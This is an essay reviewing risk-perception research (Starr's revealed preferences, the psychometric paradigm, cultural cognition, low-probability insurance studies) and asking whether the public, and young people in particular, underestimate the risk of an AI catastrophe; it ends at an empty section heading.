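# Do people, and the young in particular, underestimate the risk of an AI catastrophe? Evidence from research on risk perception

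## What it means to underestimate a catastrophe that has not happened

Risk perception is people's judgment of how dangerous something is. Psychologists began studying it after noticing that experts and lay people often disagreed about the dangers of new technologies, especially nuclear power. Their best-known method is the psychometric paradigm, in which people rate many hazards on many scales. Slovic (1987) argued in *Perception of risk* that health and safety regulators need to understand how the public thinks about hazards, or their well-intended policies may fail.

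Most Americans say they are worried about artificial intelligence (AI). In September 2026, Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, and The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a similar result from another poll. Yet people often say that the public underestimates the danger. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate for his work on neural networks, told CBS News in 2025 that "people haven't understood what's coming". Some people say this especially of the young, reasoning that they use AI every day and have grown comfortable with it. CBS News (2026) offered that reasoning about jobs rather than catastrophe.

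People who work on these risks have misjudged the public before. In 2023, 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers that might reduce them, published an article titled *The public is more concerned about AI causing extinction than we thought*. But people can worry about a danger and still underestimate it, because "underestimate" has several meanings and a poll about concern is relevant to only some of them.

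### Hazard, risk and exposure

A hazard is anything that can do harm, such as a river, a car, a virus or an AI system. Engineers define risk as the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A dam that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of bursting and drowning 5,000 people carries a risk of five deaths a year, the same as a stretch of road where five people die every year.

Perceived risk is how risky a person judges a hazard to be, and it need not be a judgment of probability. Someone may know that a dam and a road are expected to kill the same number of people over a thousand years and still call the dam more dangerous, because she minds losing a whole town at once more than the same number of deaths spread over that time. Much of the disagreement among researchers is about whether she is making a mistake.

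An AI catastrophe is an event in which AI systems, or people misusing them, kill very many people or permanently remove human control. Extinction is the extreme case. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) describes two broad paths that worry experts: people turn powerful AI into a weapon, or people lose control of it. In Gulf News' *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity*, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said an uncontrolled system might make and spread new pathogens or persuade people to start a nuclear war. He thought misuse, such as a terror attack carried out with AI's help, was the greater risk for the next year or two. Someone who fears such misuse but not loss of control is therefore still worried about an AI catastrophe.

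Estimates of the risk of catastrophe depend on the threshold for what counts as one. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* describes an expert study, run from MIT, that counted as a catastrophe more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. A cyberattack that killed nobody would qualify if its losses were large enough. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a forecasting project that uses a range of outcomes, from the loss of a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. Any event that kills a tenth of humanity also kills a thousand people, so the chance of losing at least a thousand lives must be at least as large. Someone can therefore consistently put the chance of a thousand deaths at 20 percent and the chance of extinction at 1 percent. If an expert's estimate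 of extinction differs from her 20 percent, the gap doesn't show that either of them has misjudged the risk, because they answered different questions.

Exposure is how much a hazard could harm a particular person, which can depend on what they use, where they live, what work they do and how many years they have left to live. Use matters a great deal for cars but may matter very little for an AI catastrophe, since a pathogen designed with AI's help would also reach people who had never used a chatbot. Years left to live matter more. Suppose the chance of catastrophe were 1 in 1,000 every year. Somebody with 60 years to live would face a total chance of about 6 percent, compared with about 1.5 percent for somebody with 15 years. The young are more exposed in this sense, whether or not they are more worried. Being exposed to a risk also doesn't give people influence over it. The philosopher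 Carissa Véliz remarked in The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) that the people who carry most of the risk are not the ones making the decisions.

### Probability, rank and action

Mara, a hypothetical 24-year-old bank worker, says there is a 30 percent chance that an AI catastrophe will kill most people before she retires. To call that too high or too low, we need a benchmark, meaning an estimate to compare public judgments with. If the benchmark for the same event over the same period is 5 percent, also a hypothetical figure, Mara overestimates the risk sixfold in her stated probability.

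If Mara is asked what she worries about, without any mention of AI, she might name her rent, her mother's health, a war, the climate and, after some thought, AI. Whether she has ranked AI too low depends on the rule for ordering the list. A 5 percent chance of losing most of eight billion people amounts to at least 200 million expected deaths, which puts AI far above the rent. But the rent belongs at the top if she orders her worries by how likely each is to spoil her own next year. A claim that people rank a hazard too low therefore needs a benchmark for everything else on the list as well, and a reason to prefer one ordering over another.

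The Irish Times piece opens with the question of why anyone should pay into a pension if there is a 10 percent chance that everyone will be dead by 2030. Mara pays into hers, but this is weaker evidence against her sincerity than it looks, because by her own estimate there is a 70 percent chance that no such catastrophe will come before she retires, and then she will want the money. Her voting is better evidence of how she treats the risk. She votes in every election but has never spent ten minutes finding out what a candidate would do about AI, although she says she cares how the matter turns out and thinks governments could change it. That is too little for someone who puts the risk at 30 percent, so she underestimates the risk in how she acts, even though she overestimates its probability.

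Mara's inaction would fall short of what she says she believes even if the invented 5 percent benchmark were badly wrong. But judging her by her own belief requires some idea of how much an action can achieve. A seat belt protects the person who wears it, whereas one vote hardly changes the world's chance of catastrophe. A person who believed in the 30 percent and also believed that nothing she did could matter might consistently do nothing. Critics who infer disbelief from inaction have to rule out this kind of helplessness first.

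The distinction also matters in practice, because persuading Mara to accept the benchmark would lower her number from 30 to 5 and, if anything, give her less reason to look up the candidates.

### Why a benchmark is hard to find

The benchmark for car deaths comes from counting them. If crashes kill 10,000 people a year in a country of 100 million, the average resident's yearly chance of dying in one is 1 in 10,000. Someone who estimates 1 in 100 is wrong, and next year's count will very probably confirm it. Statisticians call the set of past cases behind such an estimate a reference class, and an insurer can narrow it by age, city or type of car. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, suggest that choosing one dataset over another might change a driver's estimated risk by perhaps 20 percent, which is small enough for insurers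 to tolerate.

Narayanan and Kapoor find no reference class for extinction through AI. Others have proposed the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these bears on the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will build a superintelligent system and whether people would lose control of it.

A risk can have a benchmark even without a precedent. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can estimate how often large ones occur from the relation between an asteroid's size and the frequency of impacts. 80,000 Hours cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about one in a million for human extinction from an asteroid impact. This method works because the system is purely physical. The risk from AI depends on how the technology progresses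 and how people govern it, and no one has a comparable model of these.

Because there are no past AI catastrophes to count, the usual benchmark is a survey of experts or of forecasters with good records. In the MIT study, by IDM's account, the panel used the Delphi method, in which experts rate each risk anonymously, read one another's reasoning and revise their answers over several rounds. This limits the pressure to conform, but the experts still have no past cases to draw on. Narayanan and Kapoor observe that subjective estimates of the risk vary by orders of magnitude. When they reposted their essay in 2026, as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, they judged the newer estimates no more rigorous. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor in Canberra, told Gulf News that percentages of doom are "absolutely unscientific". Hinton called 10 percent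 "not unreasonable" in a BBC interview but, Harford reports, added that nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against simply trusting the forecasters who have done best on other questions. Suppose two forecasters work on different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. One always states the true probability. The other does too, except that he never goes below 1 percent, so he gives a one-in-a-million event a chance of one in a hundred. Each forecast gets a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Only one event in a hundred has a true probability below 1 percent, and on those events the second forecaster's score is worse by about 0.00003 points on average. Over all his forecasts, the average difference is a third of a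 millionth of a point, while luck moves any single score by about 0.2. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts for the first forecaster to have a 95 percent chance of scoring better. A forecaster with an excellent record on elections and wars could therefore still give estimates of rare disasters that are thousands of times too high.

Waiting to see what happens does not help much either. Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, made pundits accountable by tying each prediction to something measurable and setting a deadline. Harford points out that this method works poorly for a prediction that everyone will die. Nobody would be left to score the prediction if it came true, and survival would be only weak evidence against it. Forecasters who put the risk over ten years at 1 percent and at 10 percent would both expect to survive, so survival shifts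 the odds between them by a factor of only 1.1. The project Harford describes tries to get around this by also asking about smaller losses, which people can observe. That should help to the extent that small AI disasters and very large ones have the same causes.

Governments still have to set priorities, as Narayanan and Kapoor accept, and some forecasters hold that a rough probability is still useful for doing so. But saying that people underestimate the risk of AI doesn't mean the same as saying that they underestimate the risk of cars, where their estimate can be compared with a figure close to the true one. Their estimate for AI can only be compared with the answer that a particular panel gave to a particular question in a given year, and it may be below one panel's answer and above another's.

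### Three positions and where they part

Some people, including Hinton, think the public underestimates the risk. In their view, the public has not yet understood how capable AI may become and how hard it may be to control.

The opposing view is that people overestimate the risk, because a new technology they neither understand nor control frightens them more than the evidence warrants. James Hammitt, who directs the Harvard Center for Risk Analysis, compared it to air travel when he spoke to Broad and Metz for *AI could possibly end humanity*, saying that people think flying is more dangerous than driving when it is not. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus goes further in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), where he calls the end-of-the-world scenarios absurd fantasies and argues that constant attention to them has made matters worse.

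Others deny that lay judgments are estimates of probability. On this view, a person who calls AI very dangerous, or who answers "30 percent", may be expressing dread, distrust of the companies or anger at having had no say, so no one could use an expert's figure to show that the answer is too high or too low.

Comparing the public's estimates of catastrophe with an expert median settles little unless those estimates behave like probabilities. The chance of a catastrophe within a hundred years must be at least as large as the chance within ten, and a sincere estimate should not change much when a pollster rewords the question. If people's answers meet these conditions, researchers can ask how far they are from experts' figures, which experts to compare them with, and how the same people rank AI against pandemics, nuclear war and other hazards.

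The positions also interpret the effect of exposure differently. If people who live or work near a hazard consider it less dangerous than people farther away do, someone who thinks the public underestimates risk will suspect denial, while someone who thinks the public overestimates risk will say that those people know the hazard better. The finding alone doesn't show who is right. The first question about young people is whether they worry less than older people about an AI catastrophe at all.

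The last disagreement is over what it would mean if most people said they were worried but few acted on it. To anyone who takes their stated beliefs at face value, they would seem to underestimate the risk. Someone who thinks the worry was never a forecast would not draw that conclusion from their inaction.

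## How the psychometric paradigm measures perceived risk

In 1969 Chauncey Starr, an engineer at the University of California, Los Angeles, made the first well-known attempt to measure how much risk people accept. He wanted to know how safe a technology has to be before society will tolerate it. He assumed that society had already found roughly the right balance between risks and benefits by trial and error, so he looked for it in accident records and economic data instead of asking people. Researchers call this the method of revealed preferences.

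Starr estimated the risk of death and the benefit in dollars for several activities and plotted one against the other. *Revealed Preferences* (Otway and Cohen, 1975) quotes the conclusions that made his article famous. People seemed willing to accept roughly 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary ones, such as eating food preservatives. The risk they accepted seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, so they would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit. They also seemed to judge other risks against the death rate from disease.

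Otway and Cohen fitted curves to Starr's data and got different results. For voluntary activities, risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8. The curve for involuntary activities rested on only four points, one of which, natural hazards, Starr had placed arbitrarily because he had no figure for the benefit. Without that point, risk rose with the benefit to about the sixth power. The voluntary and involuntary curves also crossed, so the ratio between them depended on the size of the benefit. Otway and Cohen therefore considered any fixed ratio speculative.

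The estimates of benefit were just as fragile. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 per person per year by working out what the economy would lose without it. Otway and Cohen showed that the output of the whole electricity, gas and sanitation industry came to only about $100 per person. If acceptable risk rose with the cube of the benefit, choosing one figure over the other would change the acceptable risk of electricity by a factor of 1,000, which is as large as the supposed gap between voluntary and involuntary risks.

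Starr had attached caveats to his results, but better data would not fix a problem with his method. People accept or reject a risk according to how they perceive it, and accident records don't measure perception because they contain only the deaths.

For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic, Sarah Lichtenstein and two colleagues gave questionnaires to 76 people in Oregon, who were members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, or their relatives. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception* later explained that doubts about Starr's assumptions had prompted the study. It called the answers "expressed preferences", to distinguish them from the preferences Starr had inferred from behaviour.

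### From ratings to a map

A psychometric study begins with a list of hazards. The 1978 list had 30, including nuclear power, handguns, surgery, bicycles and food colouring. In *Rating the Risks* (1979), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein described how they had people judge overall risk. Participants ranked the hazards by risk, gave the least risky one a score of 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a score of 200 meant 20 times as risky as the least risky hazard.

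They then rated every hazard on nine seven-point scales. In *What makes risk acceptable*, Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the 1978 study with nearly the same wording, using Americans recruited online in 2013. The table lists the nine scales and the 2013 participants' average ratings of nuclear power and bicycles.

| Scale | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | Bicycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
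| Voluntariness | voluntary | involuntary | 5.1 | 1.8 |
| Immediacy | immediate death or injury | delayed death or injury | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| Knowledge among those exposed | known precisely | not known | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| Knowledge in science | known precisely | not known | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| Control | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.2 | 5.4 |
| Newness | new | old | 3.7 | 6.4 |
| Chronic or catastrophic | kills people one at a time | kills many at once | 6.0 | 2.3 |
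| Common or dread | people can think about it calmly | people dread it | 5.3 | 1.6 |
| Severity | a mishap is certain not to be fatal | a mishap is certain to be fatal | 5.7 | 3.4 |

The next step is to average the ratings across participants. Fox-Glassman and Weber had 75 usable participants, who gave 20,250 ratings on these scales. Averaging reduced these to 270 numbers, one for each hazard on each scale, and removed all information about how participants differed from one another.

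The researchers then calculate how strongly each pair of scales correlates across the hazards. A correlation of 1 means the two scales rise and fall together perfectly, 0 means they have no linear relation, and −1 means one falls exactly as the other rises. In the 2013 ratings, involuntariness and controllability correlated at −0.80, so participants tended to see hazards that people don't choose as ones they can't control. The two knowledge scales correlated at 0.85.

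When scales overlap this much, a few numbers can replace them. Factor analysis, in the form these studies use, calculates these numbers as weighted sums of the scales, called factors. The first factor captures as much as possible of the differences among hazards. The second is uncorrelated with the first and captures as much as possible of the remaining differences.

This example uses invented ratings of five hazards on four scales from 1 to 7. The last two columns give each hazard's score on the two factors, with 0 as the average across hazards.

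| Hazard | Dread | Catastrophic | New | Poorly understood | First factor | Second factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Food dye | 2 | 2 | 6 | 6 | −1.3 | 1.2 |
| Nuclear reactor | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Large dam | 6 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.9 | −0.9 |
| Airliner | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 0.0 | −0.6 |

The dread and catastrophic ratings correlate at 0.95, and the new and poorly understood ratings at 0.80. Every other correlation is zero in this example, to keep the arithmetic simple. Rescaling each column to a variance of 1 gives the four scales a total variance of 4. If two such columns have a correlation of r, their sum divided by the square root of 2 has a variance of 1 + r. The first factor, made from dread and catastrophic, therefore has a variance of 1.95, or 49 percent of the total. The second, made from new and poorly understood, has a variance of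 1.80, or 45 percent. Together, these two numbers per hazard preserve 94 percent of the variation in the original four. Real ratings are messier, because every scale usually contributes something to both factors.

Researchers name the factors themselves, based on which scales correlate with each other. In 1978 Fischhoff and his colleagues called theirs "technological risk" and "severity". The names now in common use came from later studies with more hazards and more scales.

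The best known of these is the map in Slovic's 1987 article, which places 81 hazards according to ratings on 18 characteristics. The additional characteristics include whether a hazard threatens future generations, whether its risks and benefits fall on the same people, and whether the risk is increasing. The horizontal axis is dread risk, which is higher for hazards that people see as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal, involuntary and unfairly distributed. The vertical axis is unknown risk, which is higher for hazards that people see as new, unobservable, delayed and poorly understood.

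Nuclear reactor accidents, radioactive waste and DNA technology score high on both dread and unknown risk. Nerve gas and large dams score high on dread but low on unknown risk, while microwave ovens and water chlorination are the reverse. Bicycles and power mowers score low on both. Several studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed to the hazard. Researchers have since asked people to rate AI on similar scales.

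### Thirty activities and four groups

Slovic and his colleagues gave the same list of 30 hazards to League of Women Voters members, college students, members of a business and professional club called the Active Club, and experts on risk. They ranked the hazards by each group's average rating of overall risk, with 1 as the riskiest. These are ten of them:

| Activity or technology | League members | Students | Club members | Experts |
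|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 1 | 1 | 8 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Smoking | 4 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| Police work | 8 | 8 | 7 | 17 |
| Pesticides | 9 | 4 | 15 | 8 |
| Mountain climbing | 15 | 22 | 12 | 29 |
| Swimming | 19 | 30 | 17 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 17 | 24 | 7 |
| Vaccinations | 30 | 29 | 29 | 25 |

The four groups agreed about a good deal, although people often cite the first row as proof that the public and experts see risk differently. All four put motor vehicles, handguns and smoking in the top five and vaccinations near the bottom. The lay groups differed from one another by up to seven places on nuclear power and up to eleven on pesticides.

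To explain the rankings, the researchers collected technical estimates of yearly deaths for 25 of the 30 activities. The experts' risk ratings followed these estimates so closely that *Rating the Risks* concluded that experts took risk to mean yearly deaths. The lay ratings followed the estimates only moderately. Mistaken beliefs about deaths don't fully explain this, because when Slovic and his colleagues asked lay people to estimate yearly deaths, their answers were somewhat like the technical estimates. This suggests that lay people had more than deaths in mind when they rated risk.

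Nuclear power differed from most hazards on the list in how deadly people thought a disastrous year could be. Participants estimated deaths in an average year and then how many times worse a disastrous year would be. Almost 40 percent expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power if the next year were disastrous, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. An official American study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in the coming year. The comparison is imperfect because participants may have counted later deaths from cancer. They evidently did not think nuclear power killed many people in a normal year, and their high rating of its risk came largely from what they thought it might do in an exceptional one.

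The experts rated hazards much as everyone else did on the nine scales. They too saw nuclear power as involuntary, unfamiliar and potentially catastrophic. But none of the nine ratings was related to how risky they judged a hazard to be. The experts seem to have shared the League members' view of what nuclear power was like, but not of whether those qualities made it riskier.

### What the factors predict

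Dread risk was by far the better predictor of lay people's views. The higher a hazard scored on dread risk, the riskier they thought it was, the more they wanted its risk reduced, and the stricter the regulation they wanted.

Slovic and colleagues reported the underlying correlations for 95 lay participants, again across 30 hazards. Average perceived risk correlated at 0.71 with the severity of consequences, 0.68 with dread and 0.30 with catastrophic potential. The scales behind unknown risk correlated much more weakly with perceived risk, at 0.24 for each of the knowledge scales, 0.09 for delay and 0.05 for familiarity. Voluntariness, which Starr had emphasized, correlated at −0.05, so people in this study didn't generally rate a hazard as riskier because they hadn't chosen it. This doesn't contradict Starr, who was writing about which risks people accept rather than which they consider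 large.

In the 2013 data, Fox-Glassman and Weber found that the two factors together accounted for about 60 percent of the differences in average perceived risk among the 30 hazards. Perceived risk, measured on a scale where the least risky hazard scored 10, rose by 4.4 points with each one-point increase in the dread factor. It fell by 4.5 points with each one-point increase in the unknown factor, which means that participants rated the better-known hazards as riskier.

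The choice of hazards may explain this. Smoking and handguns are old, familiar and deadly, while participants considered food colouring almost harmless and thought the public hardly knew its risks. A list with more technologies that are both new and deadly might give the opposite result. Still, these studies give little support to the idea that people judge a technology dangerous simply because it is new to them.

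Unknown risk mattered more when Slovic and his colleagues asked 78 university students to imagine an accident that killed one or two people and rate how far it would serve as a warning of similar or worse accidents. These ratings correlated at 0.58 with dread risk, 0.71 with unknown risk, and 0.92 with the two combined. People learn little about buses when one skids on ice, but a small failure in a poorly understood technology may convince them that nobody has it under control. The researchers used this difference to explain the reaction to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, which caused no immediate deaths but led to stricter regulation and higher costs throughout the industry.

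### Do the same two factors keep appearing?

The ordering of hazards has been stable. Fox-Glassman and Weber compared their participants' average ratings with those from 1978, 35 years earlier, and found rank correlations of 0.83 for perceived risk and 0.91 for perceived benefit. The ratings matched this closely even though the 1978 participants came from one civic group and the later ones from a varied online sample. In the newer study, handguns ranked as the riskiest hazard and nuclear power second. Nuclear power, which stood out on both factors in 1978, had fallen to tenth on the unknown factor.

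The findings on acceptable risk replicated less well. In 1978 participants wanted larger reductions in risk for the hazards they thought riskier, and they accepted somewhat more risk from activities they considered beneficial, as Starr had expected. Neither pattern was statistically significant in 2013, but I wouldn't put much weight on that because some of the new figures are odd. Participants who had first rated the risks apparently wanted skiing to be 12 times safer but handguns, which they considered the riskiest item on the list, only 1.1 times safer.

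The two factors reappeared with different weights. In 1978 the unknown factor accounted for 59 percent of the variation in the nine scales and the dread factor for 21 percent. In 2013 they accounted for 47 and 37 percent. Involuntariness and lack of control had also become much more closely tied to dread. Fox-Glassman and Weber suggest that round-the-clock news may have strengthened dread, while growing knowledge of these technologies weakened the unknown factor.

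The two factors are axes on a map, and much of the apparent change between 1978 and 2013 may come from where those axes happened to fall. A researcher can rotate the axes without moving the hazards relative to one another or changing how much of the variation the two factors explain together. Neither study rotated its axes after the first calculation. If we rotate those of 1978 by 40 degrees, the dread factor's share of the variation rises from 21 to 37 percent, the same as in 2013. Its correlation with involuntariness rises from 0.03 to 0.60, close to the 0.65 of 2013. Fox-Glassman and Weber also warn that both samples were too small for a quantitative comparison of the factors.

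*Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026), a study from the State University of New York at Buffalo, put these factors to a harder test. It analysed Americans' ratings of the COVID-19 pandemic, the mpox outbreak and the vaccines against each disease. For all four hazards, catastrophic impact, dread and fatal consequences grouped together, as did the two knowledge scales. But for two of the hazards, controllability and involuntary exposure formed a third factor, so these characteristics, which researchers usually assign to dread, did not reliably belong there. People may feel unable to avoid a disease without dreading it, and a single score for dread risk would hide that difference.

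### Hazards and people

Lennart Sjöberg, a Swedish psychologist, objected that averaging ratings across people makes the psychometric paradigm look more successful than it is. Suppose differences in dread among hazards contribute a variance of 1 to people's ratings of risk, and everything specific to the individual rater contributes a variance of 4. Dread then explains 1 divided by 5, or 20 percent, of the variation in individual ratings. If we average the same ratings over 100 people, the individual part shrinks to 4 divided by 100, or 0.04, and dread explains 1 divided by 1.04, or 96 percent, of the variation in the average ratings.

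Slovic and his colleagues accepted that averaging discards information about individuals. They thought it worthwhile because it gave a more stable picture of how technologies differ, and because part of what it removes is carelessness or a personal habit of avoiding extreme numbers. This is a reasonable defence of using averages to explain why the public as a whole fears nuclear power more than X-rays, but not of using the same percentages to claim that dread explains what a particular person thinks.

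A related objection is that the maps compare hazards, whereas many disputes about risk are between people. Even if people on average give higher risk ratings to the hazards they dread, it doesn't follow that the people who dread nuclear power most will rate its risk highest. Researchers have to check this separately by correlating ratings of dread and risk across people, one hazard at a time.

Slovic and his colleagues calculated these correlations across their 95 lay participants for each hazard. The correlation between dread and perceived risk averaged only 0.19, compared with 0.68 across hazards. For severity, the average was 0.26, compared with 0.71. For nuclear power, where opinions varied more, the correlations were 0.24 for dread and 0.37 for severity, while for bicycles they were 0.07 and 0.16. The researchers described this as modest support for extending their theory to individuals,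 and pointed out that if everybody in a sample dreads nuclear power equally, dread can't correlate with perceived risk, however much it matters.

Gerald Gardner and his colleagues had tried to avoid that problem by looking for people who were likely to disagree. Their 367 participants included members of the Sierra Club, an environmental organisation, as well as car-wash attendants and nuclear engineers. Slovic and his colleagues report that many of the relationships found by comparing hazards appeared again when these people's views of nuclear power were compared. So the theory applies to individuals to some extent, at least where opinion is divided, but a map of hazards doesn't show how large the effect is. A map that combines all ages can also place a technology high on dread without showing whether people of 20 dread it more or less than people of 60.

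The maps also depend on the scales that researchers choose. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people how similar various hazards were, without suggesting any characteristics, and got a different map from the one they obtained by factor analysis. People considered homicide similar to war and terrorism, although its ratings on the usual scales were very different. When Timothy Earle and Michael Lindell let people describe industrial hazards in their own words, nobody expressed concern for future generations, though that concern regularly appears when a questionnaire includes a scale for it. A high rating therefore shows that people consider a characteristic relevant once someone has mentioned it, but not that they would have thought of it themselves. Slovic and his colleagues concluded that there was no single map of how people think about risk and recommended combining several methods.

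### Culture and politics

In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the more basic objection that psychologists were studying individual minds to explain perceptions of risk that social groups produce. On their account, people fear dangers when doing so helps them defend their preferred way of life. Egalitarians worry about pollution and nuclear power because these give them grounds for restraining big business. People who value free enterprise or established authority play down the same dangers because admitting them would invite interference with institutions they support.

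Slovic and his colleagues replied that understanding how people think about risk could still inform policy, even if it couldn't settle every question. But their own table gives Douglas and Wildavsky some support. The students ranked nuclear power first and pesticides fourth, while the club members, who came from business and the professions, ranked them eighth and fifteenth. Yet the two groups gave similar average ratings on the nine scales. If they largely agreed about the characteristics of these hazards, something else must have affected how much risk they saw in them, plausibly their politics or their place in society. The table can't show which, since the groups also differed in age and occupation.

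Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, later worked with Slovic and others to combine the two approaches into a theory called cultural cognition. They argued that people's values influence their perception of risk through the processes psychologists had studied, including dread. An egalitarian will find the same information about a reactor more frightening than an individualist will, because it fits what she already believes about large corporations. On this view, a dread rating partly measures the values of the person who gives it. Douglas rejected combining the two approaches in this way.

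In surveys testing the cultural theories, researchers usually measure people's values with questionnaires and correlate the answers with their perceptions of risk. Critics, including Sjöberg, have found that values explain only a modest share of the differences in perceived risk between individuals. Sjöberg made much the same criticism of the psychometric scales.

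## The case that people underestimate the risk

The argument that people underestimate catastrophes is older than the current worry about AI, and most of the evidence for it comes from floods, car crashes and gambles for small stakes. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008) applied that evidence to threats to humanity as a whole. He reasoned that hardly anybody wants to destroy the world, so if it happens it will probably be by mistake, and it is therefore useful to know which mistakes people tend to make. He suggested that people may underestimate the risk of extinction because humanity has never experienced it. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the danger of superintelligent AI. Hinton expressed the same view that year when he said that people haven't understood what's coming, although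 he was talking about the technology rather than psychology.

People could understand every warning about AI and still do too little about the risk. Suppose an AI catastrophe has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. It almost certainly won't happen in any particular year, nobody remembers one, much of the risk lies decades ahead, and the loss is too large to picture. Psychologists have found that each of these features can lead people to give a danger less weight than its probability and size would justify. Most of the experiments study what people choose and care about, so they are better evidence that people do too little about such dangers, or rank them too low, than that people would estimate their probability too low.

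### Losses too unlikely to worry about

In the 1970s the American government offered flood insurance at heavily subsidised prices, but few people bought it. Kunreuther and Slovic (1977), in *Economics, Psychology and Protective Behavior*, described a study of the reasons. Interviewers visited 2,055 homeowners in flood-prone areas across the country and about 1,000 in earthquake-prone parts of California. Roughly half of them had insurance.

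Most of the uninsured expected no federal aid, though economists might have guessed that they were counting on the government to rescue them. Kunreuther (1982), in *Risk*, added that most of the uninsured didn't know they were eligible to buy a policy. Some homeowners had bought no insurance even though they put the chance of a disaster hitting them in the next year at 1 in 10, while others had insured themselves though they put it at 1 in 100,000. He concluded that most people in these areas had never considered how they would recover from a flood or an earthquake.

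Interviews can't easily separate the effect of a low probability from the effect of not knowing what insurance costs. Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues (1977), in *Preference for Insuring against Probable Small Losses*, therefore offered people insurance in laboratory games where they knew all the figures. In one game, participants imagined drawing a ball from each of several urns holding 1,000 balls, and lost points if the ball was blue. One urn had a single blue ball, with a loss of 1,000 points, and another had 250 blue balls, with a loss of 4 points each. The premium for every urn was 1 point, which was exactly the average loss from a draw. Participants bought more insurance for the urns with likely, small losses, although a cautious person should want it most for the urn with a single blue ball, where bad luck would be ruinous. Other participants also bought more insurance against likely,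 small losses in a five-hour computer game about running a farm, in which their earnings determined their pay.

Slovic and his colleagues discussed two explanations. One was that each further point of loss bothers people less than the point before, so losing 1,000 points doesn't feel 250 times as bad as losing 4. The other was that people refuse to protect themselves against losses whose probability is below some threshold. In Kunreuther's version, a person who thinks the probability is below her threshold ignores the consequences and doesn't consider protection. Above the threshold, she buys the amount of insurance with the highest expected utility, which is the average of how good or bad the possible outcomes are for her, weighted by their probabilities. If this is right, a discount can't persuade anyone who thinks the probability is below her threshold, which would explain why subsidies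 sold so few policies.

Ignoring small probabilities is understandable. Kunreuther and Slovic wrote that people have a "finite reservoir of concern" and couldn't lead productive lives if they worried about every unlikely threat. But if people ignore risks below some threshold, their decisions depend on the period they consider. A flood with a 1 percent chance each year has a 22 percent chance of happening at least once in 25 years. Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1985), in *Behavioral Decision Theory Perspectives on Protective Behavior*, made the same calculation for car travel. About one trip in 3.5 million ended in a fatal accident and one in 100,000 in a disabling injury. Over 50 years of driving, or about 40,000 trips, this gave a 1 percent chance of being killed and a 33 percent chance of at least one disabling injury. People asked to consider the lifetime figures viewed seat belts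 more favourably than people asked to consider one trip at a time.

The same could happen with AI, because a yearly chance small enough to ignore can add up to a substantial one over a lifetime. Others are also less likely to correct the mistake. Kunreuther observed that an accident may be very unlikely for one driver but common for an agency concerned with the whole country. An agency that sees thousands of deaths every year has reason to require seat belts even if drivers don't care. But a single worldwide catastrophe is as unlikely for the agency as for the citizen, so officials with a threshold of their own might ignore it too.

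But the laboratory result has not held up well. Theil (2000), in *To Insure or not to Insure?*, gave 118 students in Vienna similar choices, but stated the losses in money and the probabilities as the number of losses per thousand. Sixty percent preferred insurance against a 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 100,000, compared with 28 percent for a 1 in 4 chance of losing 400. Theil concluded that the unusual format had produced the original preference. Laury, McInnes and Swarthout (2009), in *Insurance decisions for low-probability losses*, also found that people bought more insurance against the less probable losses when the average loss was the same. The three researchers thought something other than low probability might explain why homeowners go uninsured.

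An average may also combine people who ignore a small risk with people who would pay a lot to avoid it. *Protecting Against Low-Probability Disasters* reports an experiment in which participants faced very small probabilities of losing large sums of money. Many would pay nothing for insurance, as the threshold model predicts, but many others would pay surprisingly large amounts. When the probabilities were ambiguous, fewer people refused to pay, and those who paid offered more. Nobody knows the probability of an AI catastrophe, so this finding suggests that people will neglect it less than a flood with known odds.

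A threshold also doesn't explain inaction by people who think the probability is high. Mara, the bank worker who put the chance of catastrophe at 30 percent, can't think it negligible. Insurance is a poor model for her inaction because a policy reliably pays the person who buys it, whereas voting doesn't reliably benefit the voter. The threshold model best fits someone who never thinks about AI until a pollster asks, and who might then sincerely say she is worried.

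### A record with no catastrophes in it

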